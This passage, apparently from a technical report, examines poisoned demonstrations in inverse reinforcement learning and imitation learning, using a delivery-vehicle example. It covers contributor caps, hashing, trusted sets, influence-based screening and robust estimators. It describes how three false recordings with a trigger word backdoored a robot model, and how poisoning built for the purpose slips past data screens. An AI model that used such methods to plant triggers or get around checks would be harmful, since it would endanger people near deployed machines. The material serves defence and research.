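| Take over existing accounts | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Add new accounts to 1,000 honest runs | 10% | 3 | 12 |
| Add new accounts to 1,000 honest runs | 50% | 20 | 100 |

The lower cap makes the attack about five times as much work only if each account is as hard to obtain as before. At $70 each, 50 accounts would cost $3,500, and a seller who really could obtain ten a day would need five days. Recruiting 100 people through a quick online check may be less safe than recruiting 20 whom the company has met. The cap must also apply to whoever directs the drivers. If one subcontractor employs eight of the 20, its manager could influence 40% of the runs.

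A contributor who stays within a limit on total runs can still supply a large share of the demonstrations of a rare situation. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs include a shortcut through a crowded street, and one person drives ten of them. That person supplies at most 5% of the dataset but half the evidence about the shortcut. The company should count contributions separately for each situation that matters, and could ask each of its 20 contributors to drive the shortcut once.

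Caps offer little protection against backdoors, which may need very few recordings. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot foundation model on 320 honest recordings of an arm placing a Lego brick. Such a model is a pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When they added three false recordings, the arm failed every trial in which a trigger word appeared in its instructions. Without the word, it still succeeded about half the time, as it had before. The delivery vehicle's three-feature reward could not respond to such a word, just as it could not respond to a sticker. A neural-network reward might learn the association, but the experiment doesn't show how many recordings that would take.

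### Recording what happens to each file

The company assumes in its threat model that nobody alters a recording after submission. To make that assumption hold, it needs a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has held or changed each file. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends two main tools. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A *digital signature* shows which key-holder approved a file. The agencies advise using signature methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer.

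For the delivery company, the guidance suggests a procedure like this:

1. The recorder in the vehicle computes a hash of the raw sensor log at the end of each run and signs it.
2. The data store checks the signature and enters the file, the contributor and the time in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but cannot change or remove them.
3. Anyone who trims, converts or relabels a recording saves the result as a new entry, documents the change and signs it. The original stays in the store.
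4. Before every training run, software checks the hashes and the database's certificate. If a check fails, the company stops the training and audits the whole database.

This would expose the editor in the earlier example, who inserted a close pass in each of 48 runs, because all 48 files would no longer match their hashes. A contributor who really drove too close to pedestrians would still pass the check, since those recordings are authentic. Newer joint guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), warns that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. NCSC-NZ also advises developers to keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it, and says prevention is often more effective than detection.

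Raw logs let the company recompute the features if the software that counts close passes is faulty. The company can also use them to check that the recorded motion is physically consistent. A simulator starts from a recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares its prediction with the next recorded state. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared should cover 4 metres in the next second. If the log puts it 7 metres further on, either a sensor failed or someone edited the file. The camera, satellite position and wheel speed should also agree.

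A replay check might have caught the false recordings in the Lego experiment. Bühler and Schutera made them by repeating the opening observation for the whole episode and replacing every action with a command to move to one fixed position. Unless the arm started in that position, the recordings would show it staying still for 15 seconds despite commands to move. An attacker who recorded the arm actually moving there would pass the check.

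One recommendation in the 2025 guidance works poorly for IRL. NSA suggests adding harmless data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples, for instance by making slightly altered copies of existing data. If the delivery company copies all its runs, it copies the manipulated ones in the same proportion, and ρ stays at 0.1. Copying helps only if the company already knows that the runs it copies are honest.

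### Learning from a small verified set

A *trusted set* is a small group of demonstrations whose origin and quality someone has checked independently. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows what such a set makes possible even when most of the remaining data are false.

If half the data are false, the false half can be a shifted copy of the honest half, and no algorithm can identify which half is genuine. In *list-decodable learning*, Charikar and colleagues therefore have the algorithm return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. False data that resemble the honest data cannot move the answer far, and false data that would shift it strongly in one direction form a separate group. *Semi-verified learning* then uses the trusted set to choose an answer from the list. The number of trusted examples needed is roughly proportional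 to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even a long list requires few of them.

Suppose attackers control 12 of the delivery company's 20 accounts, so that ρ is 0.6, and their runs average 0.50 close passes. Siding with the majority would now favour the attackers. In the ideal case, a list-decodable method would return the averages of both groups, 0.02 and 0.50. The company then examines ten trusted runs and finds no close passes. The probability of that result is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 if the honest rate is 0.02, and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 if it is 0.50, so the evidence favours 0.02 by more than 800 to one. Ten runs are too few to measure a rate of 0.02, but the company needs them only to choose between the two averages, and the estimate of 0.02 comes from the 400 honest runs in the untrusted data.

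Detecting subtler manipulation requires a larger trusted set. Distinguishing a rate of 0.02 from one of 0.068 with odds of twenty to one would take about 120 trusted runs on average.

The theory assumes nothing about the false data, but it requires the honest examples to be independent draws from one distribution with limited variance, and the trusted examples to come from that same distribution. Fifty runs by one driver are not independent, and honest drivers differ. The list might contain one answer for cautious drivers and another for hurried ones, and using the trusted set would then select the answer for whichever group its own drivers resemble.

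The guaranteed accuracy is also poor. When at least half the data are false, the error in the estimated average can be about σ/√(1 − ρ), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. For close passes alone, σ is about 0.14, so with ρ = 0.6 the formula gives 0.22, eleven times the rate the company wants to estimate. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this error. The company's example was easier than the worst case because the two groups were far apart. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies the same weakness in semi-verified learning, attributes it to the low accuracy of the lists that earlier algorithms produced, and studies when more accurate lists are possible.

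Charikar and colleagues proved their results for estimating averages and fitting statistical models, and did not study IRL. The results extend easily to maximum-entropy IRL, because that method takes only the feature averages from the demonstrations. When every action has one certain outcome, the method's distribution over trajectories also belongs to the *exponential family*, a class of models for which they prove a separate guarantee. That guarantee covers how closely the fitted model reproduces honest driving, but it does not cover the reward in places where no honest person drove, such as the new district with the tempting short cut.

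### Choosing trusted demonstrations for dangerous situations

A random sample of honest runs contains few dangerous moments. If close passes occur in one honest run in fifty, a trusted set of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing none. The company would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a situation that arises once in 500 runs.

The company should therefore list the dangerous situations and stage them, on a closed course with dummies where necessary. The most useful situations are those in which rewards that lead to the same driving on ordinary streets lead to different driving. For example, a staged delivery that the driver can complete only by passing close to a dummy would distinguish the true weight of 10 on completed trips from the misleading weight of 40. If giving up takes as long as finishing, a driver who gives up values a completed trip at less than the penalty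 of 20 for a close pass, which rules out a weight of 40.

But a trusted set full of emergencies is not drawn from the same distribution as ordinary honest driving, which breaks an assumption of semi-verified learning. For example, its average rate of close passes could be very different from the rate on normal streets. The company needs a random sample of ordinary runs to choose among overall averages, and a separate set of staged cases to compare only with other runs in the same situation.

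Several independent people should demonstrate each staged case. The NSA proposes a similar rule for web data, under which a developer trusts a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. Suppose the company picks three of its 20 contributors at random for each case, and two of the 20 are dishonest. The chance that both are picked for a given case is 1.6%, but the chance that this happens at least once in 30 cases is 38%. A majority vote is therefore not safe enough, because the two could outvote the third contributor. If the company accepts a case only when all three agree, the two cannot get a false demonstration accepted, but they can still cause disagreements that someone has to investigate.

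### When an insider corrupts the trusted set

Semi-verified learning assumes that every trusted example is genuine, so an employee who can change the trusted set has far more influence than a contributor. In the example with ρ = 0.6, the company used ten trusted runs to choose between rates of 0.02 and 0.50. Each run without a close pass favours 0.02 by a factor of about 2, while each run with one favours 0.50 by a factor of 25. Altering two of the ten runs is enough to reverse the choice. The company would then discard the honest data and train on the attackers' average. With 100 trusted runs, 18 would have to contain close passes to reverse the choice.

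The trusted set needs stricter protection than the rest of the data. Nobody who can edit the main dataset should be able to edit the trusted set, and two people from different teams should sign every change. The company could also have two teams record and store separate trusted sets. If an insider corrupts one of them, choosing from the same list with each set may give different answers. If the answers differ, the company should find out why before it trains the vehicle.

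## Screening the demonstrations for manipulation

The delivery company now knows where its 1,000 recordings came from, but two of its 20 contributors may still have driven badly on purpose. It can audit the recordings for signs of this. Some audits flag demonstrations that look unusual compared with the others or with the trusted set. Others estimate how each demonstration affects the learned reward or policy, even if the demonstration looks ordinary.

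### Looking for unusual behaviour

The simplest audit measures how far each run's feature totals are from the average of the trusted runs. It divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation so that minutes and close passes are comparable. This audit works poorly on single runs. A run with one close pass is about seven standard deviations from the honest average, so the audit would flag all 68 such runs, 18 of which are honest. It would miss the other 50 manipulated runs, which contain no close pass.

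Grouping the runs by contributor gives a much clearer signal, since honest contributors average one close pass each and dishonest ones about 25. If the company investigates anyone with five or more, an honest contributor has a 0.3% chance of reaching that threshold by chance, and the probability that any of the 18 will is about 6%. This assumes that all honest drivers have the same underlying rate of close passes, so the company should compare people who drove the same routes.

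A third audit fits maximum-entropy IRL to the trusted set alone and computes the probability of each remaining run under the fitted model. Unlike a plain distance, this probability accounts for what else the driver could have done in the same place. With an honest close-pass rate of 0.02, squeezing past a pedestrian is 49 times less likely than waiting. The company should not fit this model to the whole dataset, because the manipulated runs would shift the standard used to judge them.

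For richer recordings, a neural network can learn its own description of each trajectory. Alipanah tried this on the demonstrations from the two grid worlds, using a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and to rebuild the input from it. Alipanah's network processed the states and actions in order and was trained to rebuild the actions from the embedding and the states. It had no labels showing which trajectories were manipulated. Alipanah then projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and coloured each point by its source.

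In Four Rooms, the expert's trajectories formed a separate cluster, and the manipulated ones lay further from it as the similarity bound κ increased. Detection worked worse in CliffWorld, where manipulation did more damage. There, the expert's trajectories split into several small groups with manipulated ones scattered nearby, so the separation was visible but much weaker.

The two plots are not a fair comparison, though. The manipulated trajectories in Four Rooms had bounds from 5 to 300, while those in CliffWorld had bounds starting at 0.1, which allows very little difference from the expert. Alipanah also trained the Four Rooms network for ten times as many passes through the data. The largest bounds were well above those in the damage experiments, which stopped at 30 and 10, so some of the easily separated points represent cruder attacks than the ones tested for damage. Alipanah reported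 no detection or false-alarm rates, and concluded that an algorithm that resists false data would be safer than a separate filter.

### Tracing a result back to its demonstrations

How strange a demonstration looks is not a reliable sign of how much harm it does. The direct way to measure its effect is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means training on all the runs, training again without that one, and comparing the results. The delivery company could do this 1,000 times because a reward with three weights is quick to fit, but it would be impractical for a developer with a large neural network. An *influence function* estimates the result of the same comparison from a single trained model.

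Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied influence functions to robots trained by behaviour cloning. Their score for a demonstration ξ is

Ψ(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

J is the policy's expected return, ℓ(ξ) measures how badly the policy copies ξ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around its minimum. If training gave ξ slightly more weight, the parameters would move in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ), and multiplying by ∇J converts that movement into a change in return. Removing ξ from n demonstrations should therefore change the expected return by about −Ψ(ξ)/n.

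No one can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Agia and colleagues estimate it with a standard identity from reinforcement learning, which needs only test runs and their outcomes. The score becomes

Ψ(ξ) = average over test runs τ of [ R(τ)/T × sum of Ψₐ over all pairs of steps ]

where R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, T is the number of steps in a run, and each pair combines one step of the test run with one step of the demonstration. The term Ψₐ is the *action influence*. It estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated step (s, a) would raise the log-probability of the test action a′ in state s′:

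Ψₐ = −∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

In practice, the procedure is:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it a number of times and record each success or failure.
3. Compute the action influence of every demonstrated step on every step of the test runs.
4. Add up the influences for each demonstration, counting those on successful runs as positive and those on failed runs as negative.
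5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a proper minimum of a smooth loss. Deep networks don't satisfy this exactly, so the researchers approximated H, which also saves computation.

CUPID, a method for selecting demonstrations, was tested on RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with 300 demonstrations of mixed quality for each. Policies trained on CUPID's selection did at least as well as those trained on the selection of another method that scores quality directly, even though the other method kept demonstrations with better human ratings. The benefit varied by task. On a lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, while on the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On a real arm tying a rope in a figure of eight, curation raised the success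 rate by 38% on average.

In another hardware task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether a second book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour, and the robot learned to rely on the colour. It succeeded in 44% of tests against a white background, and in 84% after CUPID filtered the data. This accidental fault resembles a backdoor with the white background as its trigger. CUPID could trace it because every test run had that background. If a contributor had planted a trigger that the testers didn't know about, the tests would have produced no failures for CUPID to trace.

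Agia and colleagues designed CUPID to find poor data, and assumed that every demonstration completed its task. They found that CUPID's ranking of the demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 test runs on the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. Detecting rare harm takes more runs, because a delivery vehicle that makes 68 close passes in 1,000 runs has a 17% chance of making none in 25. A vehicle trained to maximise the inferred reward would make no close passes on the familiar streets, so the company would have to test it where a short cut would increase that reward.

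### Versions for safety limits, trusted examples and large models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, came closer to testing for manipulation. They deliberately added faulty demonstrations, at rates from 5% to 20%, to behaviour cloning data for six simulated control tasks. Their score for each demonstration averages its influence on breaches of safety limits, on the policy's actions (with early steps counting more), and on how errors grow as the controlled machine responds. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

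The new score beat a standard influence function in 18 of 24 combinations of task and rate. When 5% of the data for balancing a pendulum was faulty, the new score reached 1.00, compared with 0.72 for the standard score. For a heating system at 10%, the figures were 0.92 and 0.50. The new score reached only 0.67 on a simulated lunar lander at 10%, no better than the standard score, and 0.45 on a pole-balancing task at 5%, about the same as guessing. Each figure averages only three repetitions, and some results varied widely from one repetition to the next. The method also became less consistent at 15% and 20%, possibly because so much faulty data distorts the H estimate. Li and colleagues did not test the method against anyone trying to avoid a suspicious score.

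A company with a trusted set may not need test runs. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) scored demonstrations for behaviour cloning against a small set of good examples. Their method, QoQ, computes the direction in which each recorded step pushes the policy's parameters and finds the step in the good set whose direction matches it best. The step's score is how closely the two directions match, and a trajectory's score is the average over its steps. Using only the best match avoids comparing a grasping motion with irrelevant steps such as lifting.

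The researchers mixed 100 successful and 100 failed simulated attempts to put a drink can in a bin, then scored them against ten successes. Of the steps that QoQ kept, 99.4% came from successful attempts, compared with 67.8% for the better of two rival methods. With a real arm grasping a banana, the figures were 83.6% and 67.3%. The researchers knew how many attempts had succeeded and had QoQ keep exactly that number, which helped its results, but the delivery company doesn't know how many of its runs are honest.

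Averaging scores over a trajectory is better at detecting failed attempts than small edits. If someone alters one step in a five-minute run recorded once per second, that step contributes only 1/300 of the run's score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate good and bad segments within a trajectory. To detect edited files, the company should also check the lowest-scoring step in each run.

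The amount of computation required has been another obstacle, particularly for robot foundation models with billions of parameters. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients in each layer before combining them and keeps only the main directions of the matrix used in place of H. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, this reduced the calculation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. ATHENA also ranks each demonstration once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on the other tasks, then multiplies the two results so that a few tasks with strong gradients don't dominate the ranking.

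A model trained on the half of the demonstrations that ATHENA selected matched one trained on all of them under ordinary conditions (43.4% success for both) and did slightly better under randomised ones (17.3% against 15.4%). Across six real-robot tasks, training on the two-thirds that ATHENA selected led to success in 68% of trials, compared with 60% for the full set and 50% for a random two-thirds. ATHENA makes the calculation practical, but it still needs test runs for every task, and Xu and colleagues list having to collect them on real robots as a limitation.

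### From a policy to a reward's weights

These four studies scored demonstrations by their effect on a cloned policy, not on a reward. Li and colleagues' starting formula applies to any quantity that varies smoothly with the trained parameters, so a developer can replace the policy's parameters with the reward's weights. The adaptation below follows from the algebra but has not been tested experimentally.

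For maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward and certain outcomes, the calculation is simple. The gradient for one demonstration is the fitted model's feature average minus that demonstration's feature totals f. The matrix H is the covariance C of the feature totals under the fitted model. After fitting, the model's average equals the pooled average μ, so removing one of n demonstrations changes the weights by about

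Δw ≈ −C⁻¹(f − μ) / n

In the delivery example, each run has one choice between waiting and squeezing past, so the pooled close-pass rate of 0.068 gives a variance of 0.068 × 0.932 ≈ 0.063. Removing one run with a close pass increases the inferred penalty by 0.932 / (0.063 × 1,000) ≈ 0.015, and removing one run without a close pass reduces it by about 0.001.

An honest close pass and a manipulated one receive the same score because the algorithm uses only the features. The score identifies the influential runs, but the company needs other evidence to judge which ones are false. Adding up the scores by contributor helps again, since removing either dishonest contributor would make the penalty heavier by about 0.34, while removing a typical honest one would make it lighter by 0.04.

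Sums like these underestimate the effect of a large group. The sum for the two dishonest contributors is 0.68, but refitting without them would raise the penalty from 2.6 to 3.9, an increase of 1.3. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that, across a range of datasets, estimated group influences correlated strongly with the real effects but consistently understated them. One of its applications measured the influence of individual crowdworkers on a dataset. The delivery company could therefore use the estimates to rank its contributors, then refit without the suspicious ones to measure their real effect.

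The company also needs a quantity that has a meaning outside the model. Doubling every weight changes no behaviour, so a heavier penalty alone may mean nothing. The ratio of the close-pass weight to the time weight is more useful because it is the number of minutes the vehicle must save before a close pass becomes worthwhile. The true ratio is 20, and the contaminated data gives about 13.5. If the company knows roughly what the ratio should be, it can compute each contributor's influence on it without waiting for a test run to go wrong.

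### Demonstrations that act together

Leave-one-out methods can miss manipulated runs that support each other. In the new district, the vehicle takes a short cut that saves 15 minutes because it accepts a close pass for any saving over 13.5 minutes. Removing any single run doesn't change that decision, so every run appears harmless. The company would have to remove 18 runs with close passes at once to raise the threshold above 15 minutes and make the vehicle decline the short cut.

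*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. Influence is *joint* when removing several observations together changes the result a lot, even though removing any one of them changes it little. It is *masked* when an observation appears unimportant until others are removed. The exact remedy is to find the set of a given size whose removal changes the result most, but a dataset of 1,000 runs has far too many sets of 100 to try. The delivery company's twenty contributors form only 190 pairs, so it can refit its reward without each pair in turn, which covers every case in its threat model.

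Larger datasets need sampling. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) proposes measuring each observation's influence against many random subsets, in the hope that at least one subset contains no other influential observations. This also reduces *swamping*, in which influential points make ordinary ones look suspicious. Sampling individual runs would not help the delivery company, because a random half of the dataset would almost certainly include some of the 100 manipulated runs. The company could instead sample whole contributors, since choosing ten at random would exclude both dishonest ones about 24% of the time.

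### False alarms and rare honest behaviour

Suppose a screen catches 80% of manipulated runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. With 100 manipulated runs among 1,000, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones. When manipulation is rarer, a much smaller share of the alarms are correct.

| Manipulated runs among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
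| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | none |

Deleting all 125 flagged runs in the first case would leave 20 manipulated runs among 875, reducing ρ from 10% to 2.3%. In the last case, the company would delete 50 honest runs and gain nothing. The company can estimate the false-alarm rate from the trusted set, but it would need its own testers to make manipulated runs to estimate the catch rate, and those may be easier to detect than a real attacker's.

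Losing 45 honest runs at random would hardly matter, but a screen for unusual behaviour removes the unusual ones, which often contain most of the evidence about difficult choices. Suppose ten honest drivers each waited for a crowd to clear and took 20 minutes over a run. Deleting those ten runs would lower the honest average from 5.0 minutes to 4.83, and the algorithm would infer a stronger dislike of delay and a greater willingness to squeeze past the crowd. The two dishonest contributors lowered the pooled average by 0.04 minutes, so the screen would shift the average about four times as much as they did.

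Deleting all 18 honest close passes would cause the opposite error. If the remaining data contained no close passes, the fitted penalty would grow without limit, because no finite penalty would reproduce a rate of exactly zero. The vehicle might then wait indefinitely where an honest driver would edge past.

Agia and colleagues observed a similar loss with a cloned policy on a real arm. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it lifted and placed it. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, the original policy failed every time. Methods that scored demonstration quality rated the lifting runs poorly because they varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding runs and produced a policy that succeeded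 in 84% to 88% of tests. The tests included the altered bin, without which CUPID would have had no basis for favoring lifting.

For this reason, an alarm should lead to a review before anyone deletes a run. Watching 125 five-minute runs takes about ten and a half hours, which is reasonable for a vehicle that will drive among pedestrians. The reviewer should check whether something in the street explains the driver's choice, and whether the same contributor keeps making that choice without a reason.

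### Attackers who know the screen

A contributor who knows how the company screens its data can choose runs that pass. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, demonstrated this risk for linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of example with a weighted sum. They tested five screens, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of the examples. Two measured the distance from the centre of each class, and the other three flagged isolated examples, examples that the trained model fitted poorly, and examples that didn't follow the main patterns in the data. By adding 3% false data, the researchers raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

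Some of the false examples passed the screens because they lay close together and made each other look normal. The researchers chose others to fall just within the screens' limits. Older attacks, designed without considering the screens, did not get through. The simulated attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test set. The screens were automatic, so a person might still have noticed that some examples looked odd.

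The grouping problem also affects demonstrations. In the delivery dataset, 50 of the 68 runs with close passes are manipulated, so an honest close pass on an unusual street may look more isolated than a false one. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that the common screens assume false data lie far from clean data, and that they fail when an attacker places false data close to clean data.

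A recent experiment on robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings gave similar results. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered the recorded next state in up to 10% of the 5,000 steps used to update such a model. Their detector compared each step with the predictions of a clean model and added up the errors along a trajectory. It scored 0.864 on the same scale as AUROC against a crude version of the attack on a simulated pushing task, catching 40% of the manipulated data with 6% false alarms. It scored 0.509 against a version designed to keep errors at their normal size. On a simulated walking task, it caught 10% of the disguised data and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean data, no better than chance.

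The hidden attack lowered the average return by 8% on the pushing task and by 25% on a running task for a simulated dog, while less carefully hidden versions generally did more harm. When Hu and colleagues required each altered state to agree with the next recorded step, as it must in an intact trajectory, the attack became weaker but still worked. Discarding the fifth of the data with the largest errors increased the damage on the walking task. The researchers suspect that the false steps led the filter to remove clean ones. In most tests, they assumed that the attacker knew the model's parameters, and they do not rule out that stronger detectors could work.

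This attack corrupted a model of how the world responds rather than a reward. The experiment is relevant to IRL because its detector and the audits described above both rely on the assumption that harmful data must look abnormal. Alipanah's manipulated trajectories already partly violated that assumption, because they degraded the policy while staying within the bound κ.

Backdoors pose a more basic difficulty. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. A sticker that appears in every run with a close pass might be an attacker's trigger, or it might mark streets where a barrier protects pedestrians. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under that assumption, their detector has theoretical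 guarantees, and it also worked in practice. A developer who uses it has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable, since in driving data the position of the road may well be a stronger feature than any sticker.

A screen can be useful even when it fails to identify a determined attacker, because it limits what that attacker can do. Suppose the two dishonest contributors know that five close passes will trigger an investigation, so each makes four. The pooled total falls from 68 to 26 in 1,000, and the vehicle now requires a saving of about 18.6 minutes before it accepts a close pass, so it declines the 15-minute short cut. It would still wrongly accept a close pass to save 19 minutes, and the contributors could try to cause harm through features that the company doesn't monitor. The company should therefore judge each screen by the worst reward that an informed attacker could produce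 without triggering it. To reduce the remaining damage, it can give doubtful demonstrations less weight during learning.

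## Inferring the reward when some demonstrations are false

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only to compute a set of averages, which give every run the same weight. The delivery company can replace these averages with *robust estimates*, which a small number of false values cannot move far, and keep the rest of the algorithm. Statisticians have studied such estimates for decades, but researchers who applied them to demonstrations mostly trained policies directly, so their use in IRL needs separate justification.

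### Choosing what to average

A *trimmed mean* drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. The *median* is the extreme case, which keeps only the middle one or two values. A *median of means* divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

The honest contributors made a total of 18 close passes. Suppose seven made none, six made one, four made two and one made four, while the two dishonest contributors made 25 each. When the company ranks all 20 contributors by their totals, the tenth and eleventh each have one close pass in 50 runs, so the median of the contributor averages is 0.02. Dropping the two highest and two lowest contributors leaves 18 close passes in 800 runs, an average of 0.0225. The table compares these results with other ways of treating the same 1,000 runs. The last column shows how many minutes a close pass must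 save before the vehicle accepts it, which is 20 under the true reward.

| Estimate | Close passes per run | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all runs | 0.068 | 13.5 |
| Trimmed mean of single runs, dropping 100 at each end | 0 | No limit |
| Median of 20 random groups of 50 runs | About 0.06 | About 14 |
| Median of 333 random groups of three runs | 0 | No limit |
| Trimmed mean of contributor averages, dropping two at each end | 0.0225 | 19.4 |
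| Median of contributor averages | 0.02 | 20 |

The choice of groups matters more here than the choice between trimming and the median. Close passes are rare, so trimming single runs removes all 68 of them, both honest and false. Random groups of 50 contain about five false runs each, so the median is taken over groups that are nearly all contaminated. Grouping by contributor works because it confines the false runs to two groups.

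It also limits how much the two dishonest contributors can gain by changing tactics. Raising one contributor's average can never lower the trimmed mean, so they shift it most by driving as dangerously or as cautiously as possible. The trimmed mean then lies between 0.015 and 0.0225, and the vehicle takes a short cut only if it saves at least 19.4 to 21.5 minutes, depending on which tactic they choose. The short cut in the new district saves 15 minutes, so the vehicle does not take it in either case.

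In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) proved a more general bound. If an attacker can replace a share ρ of the values, and the honest values have standard deviation σ, manipulation adds an error of at most a constant times σ√ρ. No other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their rule also trims more than the number of false values, to allow for chance. For 95% confidence, the company would drop seven contributors from each end instead of two, and it would need at least about 40 contributors for the theorem to apply. To choose k, the company must also know ρ or an upper limit on it.

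The factor σ explains why the company benefits from recording many runs from each person. The standard deviation is 0.14 close passes for a single run and 0.02 for the average of 50 independent runs, and it would be 0.01 for the average of 200. Collecting more runs from the same 20 people therefore reduces the shift in a trimmed mean of contributor averages, although it did not reduce the shift in the plain average.

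Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, proved a similar result for federated Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which several agents practise the same task, observe rewards and send summaries to a central server. When the server combines the summaries with a trimmed mean, the error caused by dishonest agents is proportional to ρ/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps each agent records. They also showed that no method can avoid an error of that order. Their agents all face the same environment, but real drivers have different routes and habits, and more runs will not average those differences away.

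If the company trims each of its three features separately, the averages for close passes and minutes may come from different drivers, and perhaps no single policy could produce both. The weight updates would then never settle, so the company should let the algorithm stop when the policy comes close to the averages. With a neural-network reward, the errors also accumulate. If each of 10,000 entries in a gradient is wrong by the same small amount, the whole gradient is wrong by 100 times that amount, measured by Euclidean distance.

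### Robust Behaviour Cloning

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, applied the median of means to the training loss instead of to the data. Their method, Robust Behaviour Cloning, trains a policy alongside a rival policy:

1. Split the recorded steps at random into groups of at most 1/(3ρ) steps.
2. In each group, measure how much worse the policy predicts the recorded actions than the rival does.
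3. Find the group where this difference is the median.
4. Using that group alone, adjust the policy to reduce the difference and the rival to increase it.
5. Return to step 1 with new random groups.

In symbols, the policy π minimises, and the rival π′ maximises,

median over groups j of [ ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) ]

where ℓⱼ is the average negative log-probability of the actions in group j. The rival does best by predicting the expert's actions well, and the policy can close the gap only by doing the same.

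The limit on group size ensures that at least two-thirds of the groups contain no false steps. If there are N steps, the rule creates at least 3ρN groups, and at most ρN of them can contain a false step. The false steps therefore cannot determine the median.

The guarantee concerns the distance between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's. With high probability, the average squared distance is at most a constant times

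log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

Here |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, δ sets the chance of failure, and τ is the value of the objective when training ends. The first term matches ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data and shrinks as N grows. The second term does not shrink with N, because part of τ is proportional to ρ and the rest comes from imperfect optimisation.

Liu and colleagues state the theorem for any ρ below one half, but the size rule can be satisfied only up to ρ = 1/3, because a group must contain at least one step. At ρ = 0.2 the rule limits groups to 1.67 steps, so every group is a single step.

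They tested the method on four simulated robots, including Hopper, which has one leg and must hop forwards. The demonstrations came from publicly available policies that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning. They replaced the actions in a randomly chosen share ρ of the 60,000 recorded steps with either the most extreme values allowed or random values. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly on the corrupted data. On Hopper, Robust Behaviour Cloning stayed close to the expert's score up to ρ = 0.2, the largest share tested. With ρ fixed at 0.15, ordinary cloning still failed when given more data. The robust method took 368 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's score on Hopper, while ordinary cloning took 88 seconds on clean data.

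These corruptions resemble edits to single steps in stored files more than the work of a contributor who drives 50 consistent runs. The guarantee covers any kind of false step, but it is loose. For ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants, it allows a distance of about √0.1 ≈ 0.3 between the learned and honest probabilities. In the delivery example, manipulation raised the probability of squeezing past at the moment of choice by only 0.048, which a bound of that size would not rule out.

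Liu and colleagues did not test IRL, but their idea applies to maximum-entropy IRL because it also chooses its weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The company could compute that probability separately for each contributor and update the weights using only the contributor with the median value. Each update would then compare the policy's averages with that contributor's. In the delivery example, contributors with more close passes fit the model worse, so the median contributor made one close pass in 50 runs and the search would settle at that rate, 0.02.

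### Weights that lower the entropy

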